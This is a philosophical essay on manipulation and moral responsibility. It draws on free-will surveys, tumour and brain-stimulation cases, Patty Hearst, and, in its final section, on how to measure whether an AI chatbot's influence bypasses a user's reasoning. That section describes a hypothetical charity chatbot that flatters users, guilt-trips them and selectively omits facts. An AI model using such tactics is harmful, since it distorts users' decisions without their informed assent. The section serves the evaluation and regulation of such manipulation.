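Other critics approach the study from the incompatibilist side. In *What Makes an Intuition a Compatibilist Intuition?*, Gorin (2013) objects that the story doesn't say Bill's world is deterministic and differs in important ways from the cases incompatibilists use. He therefore thinks the data can't settle their dispute with compatibilists. Björnsson is less worried about this because Dr Z's plan had already worked on five other children, so many participants probably assumed Bill had little chance of turning out differently.

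Björnsson is more concerned about the wording. One statement about Bill's deep self was that he killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to", and another was that Dr. Z constrained him. A participant might agree with these because she thought the true source of the killing lay outside Bill, which is what incompatibilists say. Björnsson ran the study again without the references to Dr. Z. He also replaced a statement about Bill's control with one about deserving punishment, and added the statement that factors outside Bill's control ultimately explained the killing.

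Among the 301 participants analysed, manipulation still lowered the average rating for free will and responsibility from 6.6 to 5.1. But this time, judgments about corrupted information and the deep self left 43 per cent of the effect unexplained. Björnsson also compared statistical models in which the judgments influence one another in different orders. In the best-fitting models, people first decide how free and responsible Bill is, and then whether the killing reflects his deep self. If this order is right, their judgments about his deep self cannot explain why they excuse him. However, Björnsson notes that Sripada's original data fit the opposite order better.

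In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova defends the deep-self explanation against part of this criticism. Statements about what someone is like "deep down" are vague and metaphorical, so they measure people's beliefs imprecisely. In simulations, he found that this imprecision makes manipulation appear to have a separate effect, even when it affects judgments only through beliefs about the deep self. This weakens the argument from the 43 per cent, but not the argument from the order of the judgments.

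Björnsson takes his results to support incompatibilists, because much of the effect was mediated by participants' belief that factors outside Bill's control explained the killing. However, he accepts that participants may instead have been responding to bypassing, or simply to somebody's deliberate interference, and he did not ask about either. The rerun therefore reopens the possibility that history matters to people, which Sripada had dismissed, but it doesn't show whether they care about bypassing in particular or about any cause beyond a person's control.

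Researchers have had the same trouble with surveys about determinism itself. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, describes a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including Mia's having a bagel for breakfast, and asks whether anyone there could be responsible. Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias have argued that people answer no to questions like this only because they confuse determinism with a kind of bypassing in which a person's beliefs and decisions have no effect on what she does. David Rose and Shaun Nichols reported evidence for the reverse order, in which people first conclude that nobody is free and then agree that decisions have no effect. (This is a much stronger kind of bypassing than Sally's, since her decision did lead to the killing.)

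### The goddess and the aunt

Cova tested a version of Mele's story about Ernie, whom a goddess designs as a zygote. In Cova's version, the goddess Diane knows that if she creates a certain zygote, there is a 100 per cent chance that the man it becomes, Bill, will kill his aunt on his thirtieth birthday to get his inheritance early. She creates it and never interferes again. In a parallel version, Bill gives the money he has just inherited to create a homeless shelter. Each of 532 people read one of several variants, and 88 per cent of those who read the standard story gave Bill a responsibility score above neutral.

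A second study, with 1,111 participants, used less dramatic behaviour. Bill finds a wallet containing 500 dollars and either keeps the money or returns it. The text also explained more clearly that the goddess predicts this from the laws of nature and the present state of the world. This time 78 per cent of participants scored him above neutral. Most people therefore do not share the intuition that the zygote argument starts from.

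The goddess did lower Bill's scores somewhat, but only for his bad deeds. On a scale from -3 to 3, he scored 1.90 for killing his aunt if Diane had created him for that purpose and 2.73 if he had been conceived in the ordinary way. His scores for founding the shelter did not differ significantly. In the second study, Bill scored 0.85 for keeping the wallet when the story included the goddess and 1.25 when it didn't, while his scores for returning it were almost identical.

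Cova had predicted this pattern because other studies have found that people tend to think others are good deep down, which makes a bad action easier to attribute to an outside influence than a good one. He found the same pattern in a pilot study with Sripada's Bill. Being Dr Z's creation lowered Bill's score for killing Mrs White from 2.61 to 1.29, but had almost no effect when the plan was for him to save her.

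The pilot study is slightly awkward for Mele, who thinks that manipulated people deserve no credit for their good deeds. But his examples, Paul and Chuck, already had characters that conflicted with their new kindness, whereas Dr Z's Bill did not. The researchers who surveyed people about Sally suspected that participants would not praise a cruel woman whom psychologists had made kind, but they did not test this.

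Determinism had no clear effect on these judgments. Cova included versions in which the goddess could predict Bill's action with only 95 per cent probability, or 67 per cent in the second study, and overall responsibility scores did not differ significantly from those in the versions with certainty. On the question about blame alone, participants in the first study excused Bill more when the killing was certain, but this difference did not recur in the second study, which involved a wallet.

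Historical compatibilists who take a hard line on Ernie can welcome these results, since most participants held Bill responsible too. Cova also found that participants did not see Bill as entirely normal. For example, they were a little more likely to agree that his own decisions played no role in the killing. This suggests that some of those who excused him had not imagined the healthy, self-controlled man in Mele's story.

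### What a common intuition can prove

Mele doubts that untrained people's judgments about such complicated matters are significant. He would rather consult people who have thought carefully about freedom and responsibility and remain undecided about compatibilism. Cova replies that moral responsibility is not a technical notion that philosophers invented, and he sees no reason to think they have special access to the truth about it. He adds that Mele himself expected some of these undecided experts to be more lenient towards Ernie for poisoning his aunt than for making a donation, which is roughly how the public responded. Cova, an expert who has never shared the intuition about Ernie, also asks why he should worry about the argument if common sense is on his side.

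Each has a point, but how much it matters depends on how a philosopher uses the intuition. A philosopher who presents it as obvious to any sensible person has a problem if four out of five people reject it. Claiming only that careful reflection leads to it avoids this problem, but the philosopher must then explain what the reflection adds. Mele's worry about complexity is stronger for Ernie's story, which requires people to keep track of determinism and a goddess's foresight, than for Sally's, which is fairly easy to follow.

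The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* gives a more general reason to care what people think. Morality is supposed to guide human beings, so a theory that relies on intuitions most of us don't have may be too demanding. Survey results should therefore carry some weight in assessing a theory of blame, but they aren't decisive. If Björnsson is right that a radical reversal distracts us from what the person's will was like when she acted, a large majority could be mistaken in excusing Sally.

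A survey could help test this suggestion, though. Researchers could write two versions of the story of Billy, who left his children alone while he played golf, one emphasizing the manipulation and the other emphasizing that he could have stayed, and compare people's verdicts. If the verdicts barely differed, it would be harder to dismiss the excuse as an effect of what the story draws attention to.

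The surveys have weaknesses even as a record of what people think. Participants do not always understand the questions as intended. In his pilot, Cova found that many people who were asked whether Bill was "morally responsible" for saving Mrs White thought the question was whether he had a duty to save her. Murray and Lombrozo replaced many people in each experiment, often because they had failed a simple comprehension check, and in one experiment they excluded 202 people to reach a sample of 480. Like Phillips and Shaw, they recruited only people in the United States, through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, which Sripada and Björnsson also used. Cova used a different online service, but he points out that it is unclear whether every language has a concept of free will. A majority among English-speaking volunteers on the internet is therefore weak evidence of what people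 in general would say, particularly on questions that use the phrase "free will".

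## Clinical and legal cases of altered values

Survey participants judge events that have never happened, since nobody can yet replace one adult's values with another's overnight. De Marco doesn't expect this to become possible in the near future. But tumours, medical treatments and kidnappers do change what people want, sometimes within weeks and without their consent. Most of these people differ from Sally in an important way, because illness or captivity also weakened abilities that the psychologists left intact in her.

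### A tumour that came back

In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old man who had started collecting pornography, some of it involving children, and had made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter (retold in Pernu and Elzein's 2020 *From Neuroscience to Law*). He had no previous record of sexual interest in children. He was convicted of child molestation for the advances, and later went to hospital with a headache, where he propositioned female staff and said he was afraid he would rape his landlady. He also had trouble with his balance and seemed unconcerned that he had urinated on himself. A scan showed a large tumour displacing his right orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that helps to control impulses.

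After surgeons removed the tumour, he completed a programme for sexual compulsion and went home. A year later the headaches came back and he began secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had regrown, and his symptoms subsided again after surgeons removed it.

The behaviour subsided both times the tumour was removed and returned when it regrew, so the tumour very probably caused it. Pernu and Elzein think this is why we are inclined to see the tumour, and not the man, as the source of what he did. But the sequence doesn't show whether the tumour gave him a new desire or weakened his control over one he already had, since removing it would have stopped the behaviour either way. Burns told CBS News, in *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, that the tumour might have released existing urges, and the review *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia* also mentions an underlying orientation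 as a possibility.

This difference matters to the dispute over history. If the tumour produced a new desire, the man resembles Judith, or a milder version of Natalie in the electromagnetic storm. If it only weakened his control, his present condition excuses him, as both Frankfurt and Mele can accept. The man said he had tried to restrain himself, so he probably didn't endorse his urges the way Sally endorsed hers.

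Other cases suggest that loss of control is the more common problem. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, found 64 published cases in which sexual behaviour towards children was associated with brain disease or injury. All but one of the patients were men, and the behaviour began at an average age of about 53. Most were also impulsive in other ways, such as shoplifting, overeating, making poor financial decisions or propositioning adults. Joyal concludes that these patients had generally become disinhibited or hypersexual rather than acquiring a new sexual preference. In the expert consensus *Acquired Pedophilia*, more than four-fifths of participants agreed that orbitofrontal damage could cause such behaviour because this region matters for impulse control.

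The evidence has large gaps, however. Only 26 of the 64 reports recorded the patient's earlier sexual interests, and five of those patients had been attracted to children before. Few reports described patients' sexual fantasies, which would help distinguish a new preference from a loss of restraint.

Joyal notes that patients often still know that their actions are wrong. Courts therefore tend to hold them responsible, but he thinks their impaired control should reduce their criminal responsibility. A non-historical theorist can agree with him, so the tumour case gives the historical view little support, even though it is often the first real example people think of when they hear about Sally.

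A patient who committed a single act before anyone found the illness is even harder to judge. *Sexual assault by a gynecologist with two frontal lobe meningiomas* (Occhipinti, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor in his seventies whom a young patient accused of sexual violence. Months after the alleged assault, he showed signs of cognitive decline, and a scan revealed two tumours. The scan can't establish how much control he had on the day of the alleged assault. Doctors could compare the behaviour of Burns and Swerdlow's patient with and without the tumour, but a single past act allows no such comparison.

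Brain damage can also make someone easier to live with. Pernu and Elzein mention a man in his early thirties, with a history of violence, who injured his prefrontal cortex when he tried to kill himself with a crossbow. He became docile, sociable and "inappropriately cheerful". He resembles Chuck on his day of charity, but he could have become docile and cheerful without coming to care about anyone. Valuing, in Mele's sense, also involves a belief about what is good. Doctors rarely record such beliefs, so it is hard to tell from a clinical report whether a patient's values changed or only his mood and self-control.

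### Personality after deep brain stimulation

Doctors use deep brain stimulation mainly to treat movement problems such as those of Parkinson's disease. Because they can adjust the current after the operation, they can sometimes test whether stimulation is causing a change in behaviour. In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh (2020) mentions patients who became hypersexual and others who became apathetic. Stimulation can also cause mania. According to the review *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, patients felt euphoric, slept little and had grandiose ideas, and some gambled or drove dangerously. Doctors could treat the mania by reducing the stimulation or moving it to a different part of the electrode, though the mania sometimes persisted after stimulation stopped.

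A manic patient who gambles may do so wholeheartedly, which makes him more like Sally than like someone who struggles with an urge. But racing thoughts and delusions make him less able to assess what he wants, so a non-historical theorist can excuse him too. He also agreed to the operation, though how much his consent matters depends on whether his doctors warned him that it could cause mania as well as steady his hand.

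Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation changes personality. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, complained that ethicists had come to treat such changes as an established fact. They searched more than 1,535 articles for evidence of them. Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams*, report that only 21 of 64 papers from this search identified personality changes, and that Gilbert and colleagues thought only eight of the 21 provided significant evidence. Because these figures count papers rather than patients, they don't measure how likely a patient's personality is to change.

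Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that the trials Gilbert and colleagues wanted might be unable to show whether stimulation directly causes the changes. Parkinson's disease can itself alter behaviour, as can the drugs for it, which doctors often adjust after surgery. Gilbert and colleagues answered critics in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020), saying that researchers needed better instruments to find out whether stimulation alone was responsible. They also warned that unfounded claims might frighten patients away from a useful treatment. A few years later, a scoping review of the ethical literature, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, covered 77 publications, of which 65 were opinion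 pieces or literature reviews and only two contained quantitative data.

In the most relevant study, *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked patients with Parkinson's disease before surgery to name three personal characteristics they were afraid of losing, such as humour or kindness. The patients and people close to them rated how strongly the patients showed these characteristics before surgery and six and twelve months afterwards. Among the 49 patients who completed the study, the average ratings rose. Six months after surgery, 23 patients showed a meaningful increase in at least one characteristic and four showed a meaningful decrease.

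The ratings from relatives and friends, which largely agreed with the patients' own, are important because a patient whose standards had changed along with his character might not notice that he had lost anything. But the study had no comparison group, and it could easily have missed a new desire, such as an urge to gamble, that nobody had thought to worry about. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, had already named the lack of randomised trials as a general weakness of this research. The results suggest that patients seldom lose what they most care about, but they don't rule out rarer and stranger changes.

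Some treatments are meant to change how the patient thinks. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* describes patients who think more clearly and behave more as they want to once stimulation suppresses their obsessive thoughts. Such a patient would probably pass Sharp and Wasserman's test. A bypassing theorist need not object to the change either, since the patient asked for it and it strengthened his control over his own mind.

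### Compulsory treatment of offenders

Some jurisdictions allow the state to give sexual offenders, without their consent, drugs that lower their testosterone and so their libido. Testosterone usually recovers after the last dose, although this can take months. De Marco considers these drugs together with treatments that states might use in future, such as drugs to increase empathy and brain stimulation to reduce aggression. He argues that the better a compulsory treatment reforms offenders, the more likely it is to make some of their later actions unfree.

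A treatment has to change an offender substantially to reform him, and on bypassing views substantial changes are the ones that threaten freedom. States would also probably reserve compulsory treatment for serious or repeat offenders, who may need to change the most.

The change also has to last. Like Judith, an offender who disapproves of his new attitudes would need a real opportunity to get rid of them or learn to resist them. De Marco points out that the state has a reason to withhold this opportunity, because the offender might use it to return to crime. If he made progress on his own, the next dose could reverse it.

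De Marco agrees that the freedom to commit serious crimes such as rape or murder may have no value, but he is concerned about the other things that the offender does. If a man becomes considerate through compulsory treatment, his considerate actions may be no more free than Paul's loan. De Marco compares the offender with two people who change just as much. One gives valid consent to the same treatment, and the other reforms through a new method of teaching that engages his capacities for mental control. Both may be just as unable as the offender to commit their old crimes, but bypassing views don't imply that they act unfreely.

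The state could reduce the problem by offering therapy that helped the offender assess his new attitudes and perhaps endorse them. A treatment might also make him better at recognising reasons, which would increase his freedom in one respect even though bypassing reduced it in another. De Marco says that if the change is extreme enough to satisfy NFMR, this improvement can't make the offender's action free. For smaller changes, he thinks the overall effect would be hard to determine.

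A treatment's effectiveness is only a rough guide to how much it threatens freedom. Suppose a drug weakens sexual urges that a man has fought for years. His other values are intact, and he can use them to approve of the change immediately. A second man takes the same drug but never saw anything wrong with his urges. Like Matt, the father who lost his parental values, he gains no new attitudes but loses one that used to compete with the rest. The drug might prevent reoffending equally well in both men but threaten only the second man's freedom. This qualifies De Marco's argument but does not defeat it, because the first man would probably have agreed to the treatment, and a state that compels treatment will mostly compel people like the second.

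### Patty Hearst and the brainwashing defence

Captors can change people's values without touching their brains. In February 1974 a small armed group called the Symbionese Liberation Army kidnapped Patty Hearst, the 19-year-old granddaughter of a newspaper magnate, from her flat in California. By her account, they kept her blindfolded in closets for nearly two months, threatened to kill her, lectured her on politics and sexually assaulted her. In April she announced on tape that she had joined them, and less than two weeks later she helped them rob a bank. In May she fired a gun to help two members of the group escape from a shop. When the police found her in September 1975, she gave her occupation as "urban guerrilla".

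At her 1976 trial, Hearst's lawyers argued that she had robbed the bank under duress. Psychiatrists compared her to prisoners of war who had broken down in captivity, while prosecution experts described her as a willing participant. The jury convicted her, and she served about 22 months before President Carter commuted her sentence. President Clinton later pardoned her.

The two parts of her defence were hard to reconcile. Someone who acts under duress, like a robbery victim, still has her old values. If Hearst had really become a revolutionary, she needed a different excuse, because she would have wanted to rob the bank even without the threats. Duress also did not easily explain the shooting in May, when she was alone in a van and could have driven away.

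In 1978 the legal scholar Richard Delgado proposed a defence for this second situation. A crime usually requires a guilty mind, and Delgado argued that a brainwashed defendant may have one that isn't her own, because her captors instilled it for their own purposes. Joshua Dressler replied in 1979 that criminal liability depends on whether the defendant intended the act, not on where the intention came from. He thought that if the law excused people because others had shaped their values, it would be hard to refuse the same excuse to people shaped by poverty and neglect, and the law would end up treating everyone's behaviour as determined.

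Bypassing theorists can answer part of Dressler's objection, since they don't excuse people merely for having values shaped by outside influences, as everyone does. To excuse Hearst, though, they would have to show that her captors bypassed her capacities for mental control, and the facts don't clearly support this. Her captors gave her political arguments that she could consider, but they also isolated her, frightened her and controlled nearly everything she heard, which made it hard for her to consider those arguments well. Christman thinks these conditions distort reflection. Her captivity is more accurately described as weakening her capacities than as bypassing them altogether.

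Research on other captives suggests that such changes often fade. After the Korean War, when many Americans feared that China had learned to brainwash prisoners, thousands of American prisoners went home and 21 refused. Most of the 21 later left China. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners, found that their captors had gotten a good deal of collaboration but made few lasting converts. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through "thought reform" in China. Many of the Westerners left prison confused about what they believed, but only a few remained sympathetic to their captors' views for long.

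Studies of religious movements found similar results in people who were free to leave. Eileen Barker followed people who attended Unification Church workshops in Britain around 1979, when newspapers often accused the church of brainwashing. About nine in ten didn't join, and most of those who did left within a couple of years.

Hearst too had repudiated the group by the time of her trial. She may have only pretended to believe in it, or she may have believed in it until she got away. Either way, many of her old values had probably survived. Sally's psychologists had to operate again to restore her old values, whereas captives often recover theirs when their surroundings change. It is unclear whether Hearst could have drawn on her surviving values to resist in April 1974. If she could, a historical theorist might reasonably blame her less without excusing her completely.

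American criminal courts have not adopted Delgado's defence. A defendant who claims she was brainwashed usually has to show duress, insanity or a lack of the required intent. In 1990 a federal judge barred expert testimony that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed Steven Fishman, who was charged with mail fraud, because scientists did not generally accept the theory behind the testimony. Lee Boyd Malvo, who was 17 when he took part in the 2002 sniper shootings around Washington, argued that an older man had indoctrinated him until he was legally insane. A Virginia jury convicted him of murder but chose life imprisonment over the death penalty. The jurors may have thought the indoctrination reduced his blame, but his age could also explain their choice.

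Civil courts have been somewhat more receptive. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California allowed former members of the Unification Church to sue because recruiters had concealed their connection to the church. But a court can hold a manipulator liable without deciding whether his victim is responsible for what she did afterwards. The criminal courts' reluctance isn't strong evidence against the historical view either. Judges also have to worry about unreliable experts and false claims, which don't arise in a thought experiment that stipulates what happened to Sally.

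### Robert Harris

Dressler's worry about people formed by neglect applies to Robert Harris, the murderer whose brutal life left Watson ambivalent about blaming him. Watson drew on newspaper reports, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*. In one, Harris's sister remembers him as the most sensitive of the children, a boy who loved animals and cried at *Bambi*. He went into federal youth detention at 14, where other inmates raped him, and he came out hardened and cruel to animals.

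Harris therefore lost better values, as Sally did, but he lost them over many years and nobody implanted new ones. His parents and fellow inmates mistreated him while his capacities for mental control were still developing. NFMR doesn't apply to him, because the change was neither sudden nor recent and he had no long-standing adult values for it to replace. McKenna's condition might apply, if Harris never had a real opportunity to assess what he was becoming. But it could then excuse a great many other people with bad childhoods, which Dressler feared. Delgado was less worried by this, and in 1985 he published an article on whether the law should recognise severe deprivation as a defence.

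Part of Watson's ambivalence comes from seeing that Harris was a victim as well as a murderer, and part from the thought that we might have turned out like him if we had lived his life. The first may give us reason to sympathize with Harris without excusing him, as McKenna suggests about Beth. The second applies to anyone whose upbringing influenced his character, so it can't by itself distinguish Harris from other murderers.

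The case challenges the non-historical view only if Harris was unimpaired. Before California executed him in 1992, his lawyers sought clemency on the grounds that his mother's drinking during pregnancy had damaged his brain. If they were right, Frankfurt could point to a present impairment without mentioning Harris's childhood. Philosophers cannot stipulate that Harris's brain was healthy, as they can with Sally's.

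## Defining and testing for bypassing when an AI influences a user

Like Patty Hearst's captors, an AI system that talks with people influences them through what they perceive. It can't operate on a user's brain, so it can change her values only through words, images and sounds. Honest persuaders use the same route, so we can't identify bypassing from the route alone, the way we could when scientists changed Paul in his sleep. We have to find out what part the user's own capacities for mental control played in the change.

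Suppose that Nora talks to an animal charity's chatbot. She rates how much she cares about farm animals at 50 out of 100 before the conversation and at 60 afterwards. The chatbot told her some true things about how farmers keep pigs, but it also flattered her and made her feel guilty about her breakfast. If her rating rose because she assessed the facts, she changed in the ordinary way. But if flattery and guilt raised it without giving her anything to assess, at least part of the change bypassed her capacities.

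A bypassing theorist needs to know whether any bypassing took place before judging whether Nora is responsible for what she does next. But finding this out would not settle the question. Mele's character Carl is still responsible for his snacking when subliminal messages add to his urges, and a change of ten points on a scale is far smaller than a radical reversal.

### Klenk's objections to the criterion

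Many writers identify manipulation with influence that bypasses rationality. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) argues that this criterion is a poor choice for designers of AI systems. It covers too much, because people accept most testimony at face value once they think the source is credible, and often use rules of thumb, such as choosing the option they recognise, without deliberating. Influence that works in these ways is usually not manipulative. The criterion also covers too little, because peer pressure and charm can manipulate someone without seeming to bypass her rationality. Finally, it is harder to turn into a measure than a rival criterion, which defines manipulation as influence that stays hidden from its target.

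Klenk takes bypassing rationality to mean bypassing conscious deliberation. Mele's capacities for mental control are broader, and they can arguably play a part when nobody deliberates. If Nora takes a vet's word about pigs, she doesn't weigh any evidence, but she would have become suspicious if the vet had contradicted herself or had been selling something. A bypassing theorist can say that Nora's capacities were working the whole time, so testimony is not a counterexample. However, a researcher can look for conscious deliberation by asking Nora to think aloud, but can't observe a capacity that would have made her suspicious only if something had seemed wrong. The broader definition is more plausible but makes bypassing harder to measure, so Klenk's complaint about measurement becomes more serious.

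Charm and peer pressure are less of a problem for Mele. A teenager who drinks because his friends will otherwise laugh at him may have weighed his options accurately. Perhaps his friends manipulated him, but he acted on values he already had, as a robbery victim does when he hands over his money. So bypassing is a poor definition of manipulation. Mele doesn't need it to define manipulation, because he uses it to explain why some people aren't responsible, and few readers would excuse the teenager completely.

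Klenk prefers an "indifference" criterion, on which an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the influencer did not choose it in order to reveal reasons to the other person. For example, a shop owner might use software that tries out several web page designs and automatically keeps whichever sells best. The winning design may be manipulative even though the owner never meant to trick anyone, and Klenk's criterion covers this case. But applying the criterion requires no facts about the customer's mind. The software might also settle on a sound argument because it sells, and a customer who bought something because of that argument would have used her capacities normally.

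### Other ways to classify influence

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on a definition. They describe four features that one might include:

- incentives, meaning whether influencing people would earn the system more reward in training;
- intent, meaning whether we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective;
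- covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her;
- harm.

Of these, only covertness is about the user's state of mind, and it differs from bypassing. Klenk mentions an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies. The smell may influence buyers even if they know what she is doing. Conversely, Nora might assess the charity's facts well without realising that it picked them to influence her.

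Carroll and colleagues also explain why covertness and harm are hard to measure. Users can be wrong about how a system works, and even its designers may not fully understand it. Asking people whether a system changed them may itself incline them to say yes. To measure harm, researchers need a baseline for the user. Her state before she used the system is a poor choice, because people change anyway, often for the better. A more suitable baseline is how she would have changed without the system, but researchers can only estimate that.

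*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) treats bypassing as one of many possible objections to an influence. The name stands for secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity, the last of which includes influence that serves somebody else's interests. Under agency it lists five complaints: the influence removes options, attaches penalties or offers to them, happens without consent, bypasses reason or is difficult to resist. It makes sense to separate the last two because Carl could resist his extra urges, while a gunman's threat may be almost irresistible without bypassing anything.

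Their examples of bypassing reason include repeating a claim until people find it true, burying relevant information under irrelevant information, arousing fear, and applying group pressure. Klenk, however, gives peer pressure as an example of manipulation that does not seem to bypass rationality. If specialists classify the same tactic in opposite ways, the people who label conversations for an experiment may well do so too.

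### What EU law prohibits

A definition of manipulation has legal consequences in the European Union, where Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some manipulative systems. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the provision into four conditions, all of which must hold:

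1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision that those people would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

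The guidelines come closest to the philosophers' notion when they describe subliminal techniques, which "bypass a person's rational defences". But the second condition covers much more than bypassing, including false information that deceives people and influence that they notice but can't control or resist. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, since a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data.

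The ban is also much narrower because it requires significant harm. According to the European Commission, it would not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because any discomfort is temporary and their health improves. A bypassing theorist could still ask how much credit a smoker deserves for quitting, as she does about Paul and his loan. The guidelines also allow an app that teaches a language subliminally if its users know about the technique and freely consent. This fits De Marco's view that informed consent prevents full bypassing.

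Article 5 therefore regulates what companies may do to users, but it does not settle what users are responsible for afterwards. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a definition closer to bypassing in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They say that a manipulator influences someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening her capacity to reason. In rational persuasion, by contrast, a person changes her mind only if the evidence withstands her scrutiny. They count manipulation as a harm in itself, which they call process harm, even if the attempt fails. If it succeeds and the person ends up worse off,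 there is also outcome harm, the kind on which Article 5 depends.

### Five candidate tests

These definitions and the philosophers' conditions suggest five questions a researcher could ask about Nora. The table gives a possible way to answer each. Only one of these measures, the count of manipulative tactics, has been used in one of the sources. The disclosure question adapts a test that philosophers proposed for imagined cases. The other three questions were constructed for this section, each by extending an idea from the literature.

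| Question | Possible measure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Did she weigh reasons? | Before and after the conversation, she lists considerations on both sides and says what would change her mind | Constructed from Mele's list of capacities and the definition of rational persuasion in Akbulut and colleagues |
| Would the change have vanished if the reasons had been bad? | Some users, chosen at random, get a message with the same tone but worthless arguments | Constructed from the same definition |
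| Would she still accept the change if she knew how it came about? | Researchers explain how the chatbot influenced her, and she gives her rating again a week later | Adapted from Christman's test, with a similar idea in the guidelines of the European Commission |
| Did she have time and outside sources to reconsider? | Researchers record how long she had before acting and which other sources she could consult | Constructed from Fischer's and McKenna's requirement of an opportunity |
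| Did the system use listed manipulative tactics? | Raters or software count the tactics in the transcript | Akbulut and colleagues |

Each test can report bypassing that never happened, which is a false positive, or miss bypassing that did happen, which is a false negative.

Asking whether Nora weighed reasons would wrongly indicate bypassing if she simply believed a trustworthy vet. It would miss bypassing if she reasoned carefully from values somebody else had given her, as Sally did when she thought over her plan to kill George. Even if nobody has changed her values, Nora might write a sensible list of facts about pigs when guilt alone had persuaded her.

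Replacing the good arguments with worthless ones avoids this problem, because researchers don't have to rely on what Nora believes about herself. Suppose the real message raises users' ratings by 10 points on average and the version with worthless arguments raises them by 4. Then about 4 of the 10 points did not depend on the quality of the arguments. But some users may have thought hard about the worthless arguments and failed to spot what was wrong with them, and their mistake would look like bypassing. The test would also miss bypassing that had already altered a user's standards for a good argument. Sally's decision, for example, did depend on reasons, because she would have dropped her plan if she had found a reason against it that mattered by Chuck's standards. And because the test compares groups, it can't show whether Nora would have changed her mind without the good arguments.

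Christman asks whether people would accept their own history, and an experiment could test this by telling users how a system influenced them. The guidelines similarly describe manipulated people as making decisions they might not have made "if they were fully aware of the influences at play". Nora might be so annoyed by the flattery that she rejected a conclusion she had reached by good reasoning, which would be a false positive. The explanation might also persuade her that the chatbot had changed her more than it really had. A false negative could arise if the influence made the user less likely to object, as when Sadie's surgeon weakened her dislike of interference. A chatbot could do this by making users so fond of it that they no longer minded what it had done.

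Whether a user had time to reconsider and access to outside sources is easier to record, but these measures can mislead too. Klenk mentions a passenger who shouts to warn a driver about an accident. The driver has no chance to reconsider, yet the passenger does nothing wrong and gives him an excellent reason to brake. The measures can also produce a false negative. If Paul had a month and a good library before taking out his loan, he would still judge what he read by the values the scientists gave him.

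Counting tactics has the advantage of requiring only the transcript. But Klenk doubts that wording alone can reveal manipulation, because "you promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. A rater who counts every such sentence will produce false positives. The rater may also miss a chatbot that uses no listed tactic and states only true facts, but systematically leaves out everything on the other side. Akbulut and colleagues themselves found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people.

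The first four tests all depend, directly or indirectly, on the user's current judgment. If the system has changed her standards, it can distort all four results in the same direction, which makes agreement among them weaker evidence than it seems. Counting tactics avoids this problem, provided the system hasn't also changed the raters' standards, but it can't establish what happened in the user's mind.

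Combining the tests doesn't remove the difficulty. Klenk points out that a definition that counts an influence as manipulative when it meets any one of several criteria includes the false positives of each. If a researcher instead required a positive result on all five tests, a false negative on any one of them would make the researcher miss a real case.

### Dividing a change into paths

The tests treat Nora's change as a whole, but both the facts and the flattery may have contributed to it. A causal graph can represent these contributions separately. It is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one point to another means that the first directly affects the second. Let *A* be 1 if the chatbot sends its message and 0 if not. Let *R* be Nora's reasoned assessment of how strongly the facts support caring more about farm animals. Let *V* be her rating. Arrows run from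 *A* to *R*, from *R* to *V*, and directly from *A* to *V*. The last arrow represents any effect the flattery and guilt have on her rating without changing her assessment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *R* = 2*A* and *V* = 50 + 3*R* + 4*A*. Without the message, *R* is 0 and *V* is 50. With it, *R* is 2 and *V* is 50 + 6 + 4, or 60.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the path-specific effect, which measures how much of a message's effect travels along a chosen path in a causal diagram. To calculate it, we let the message act along the arrows we are interested in and keep everything along the other arrows as it would have been without the message.

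| Where the message has its effect | *R* | *V* | Change in *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Only through her reasoning | 2 | 50 + 6 + 0 = 56 | 6 |
| Only around her reasoning | 0 | 50 + 0 + 4 = 54 | 4 |
| Along both paths | 2 | 50 + 6 + 4 = 60 | 10 |

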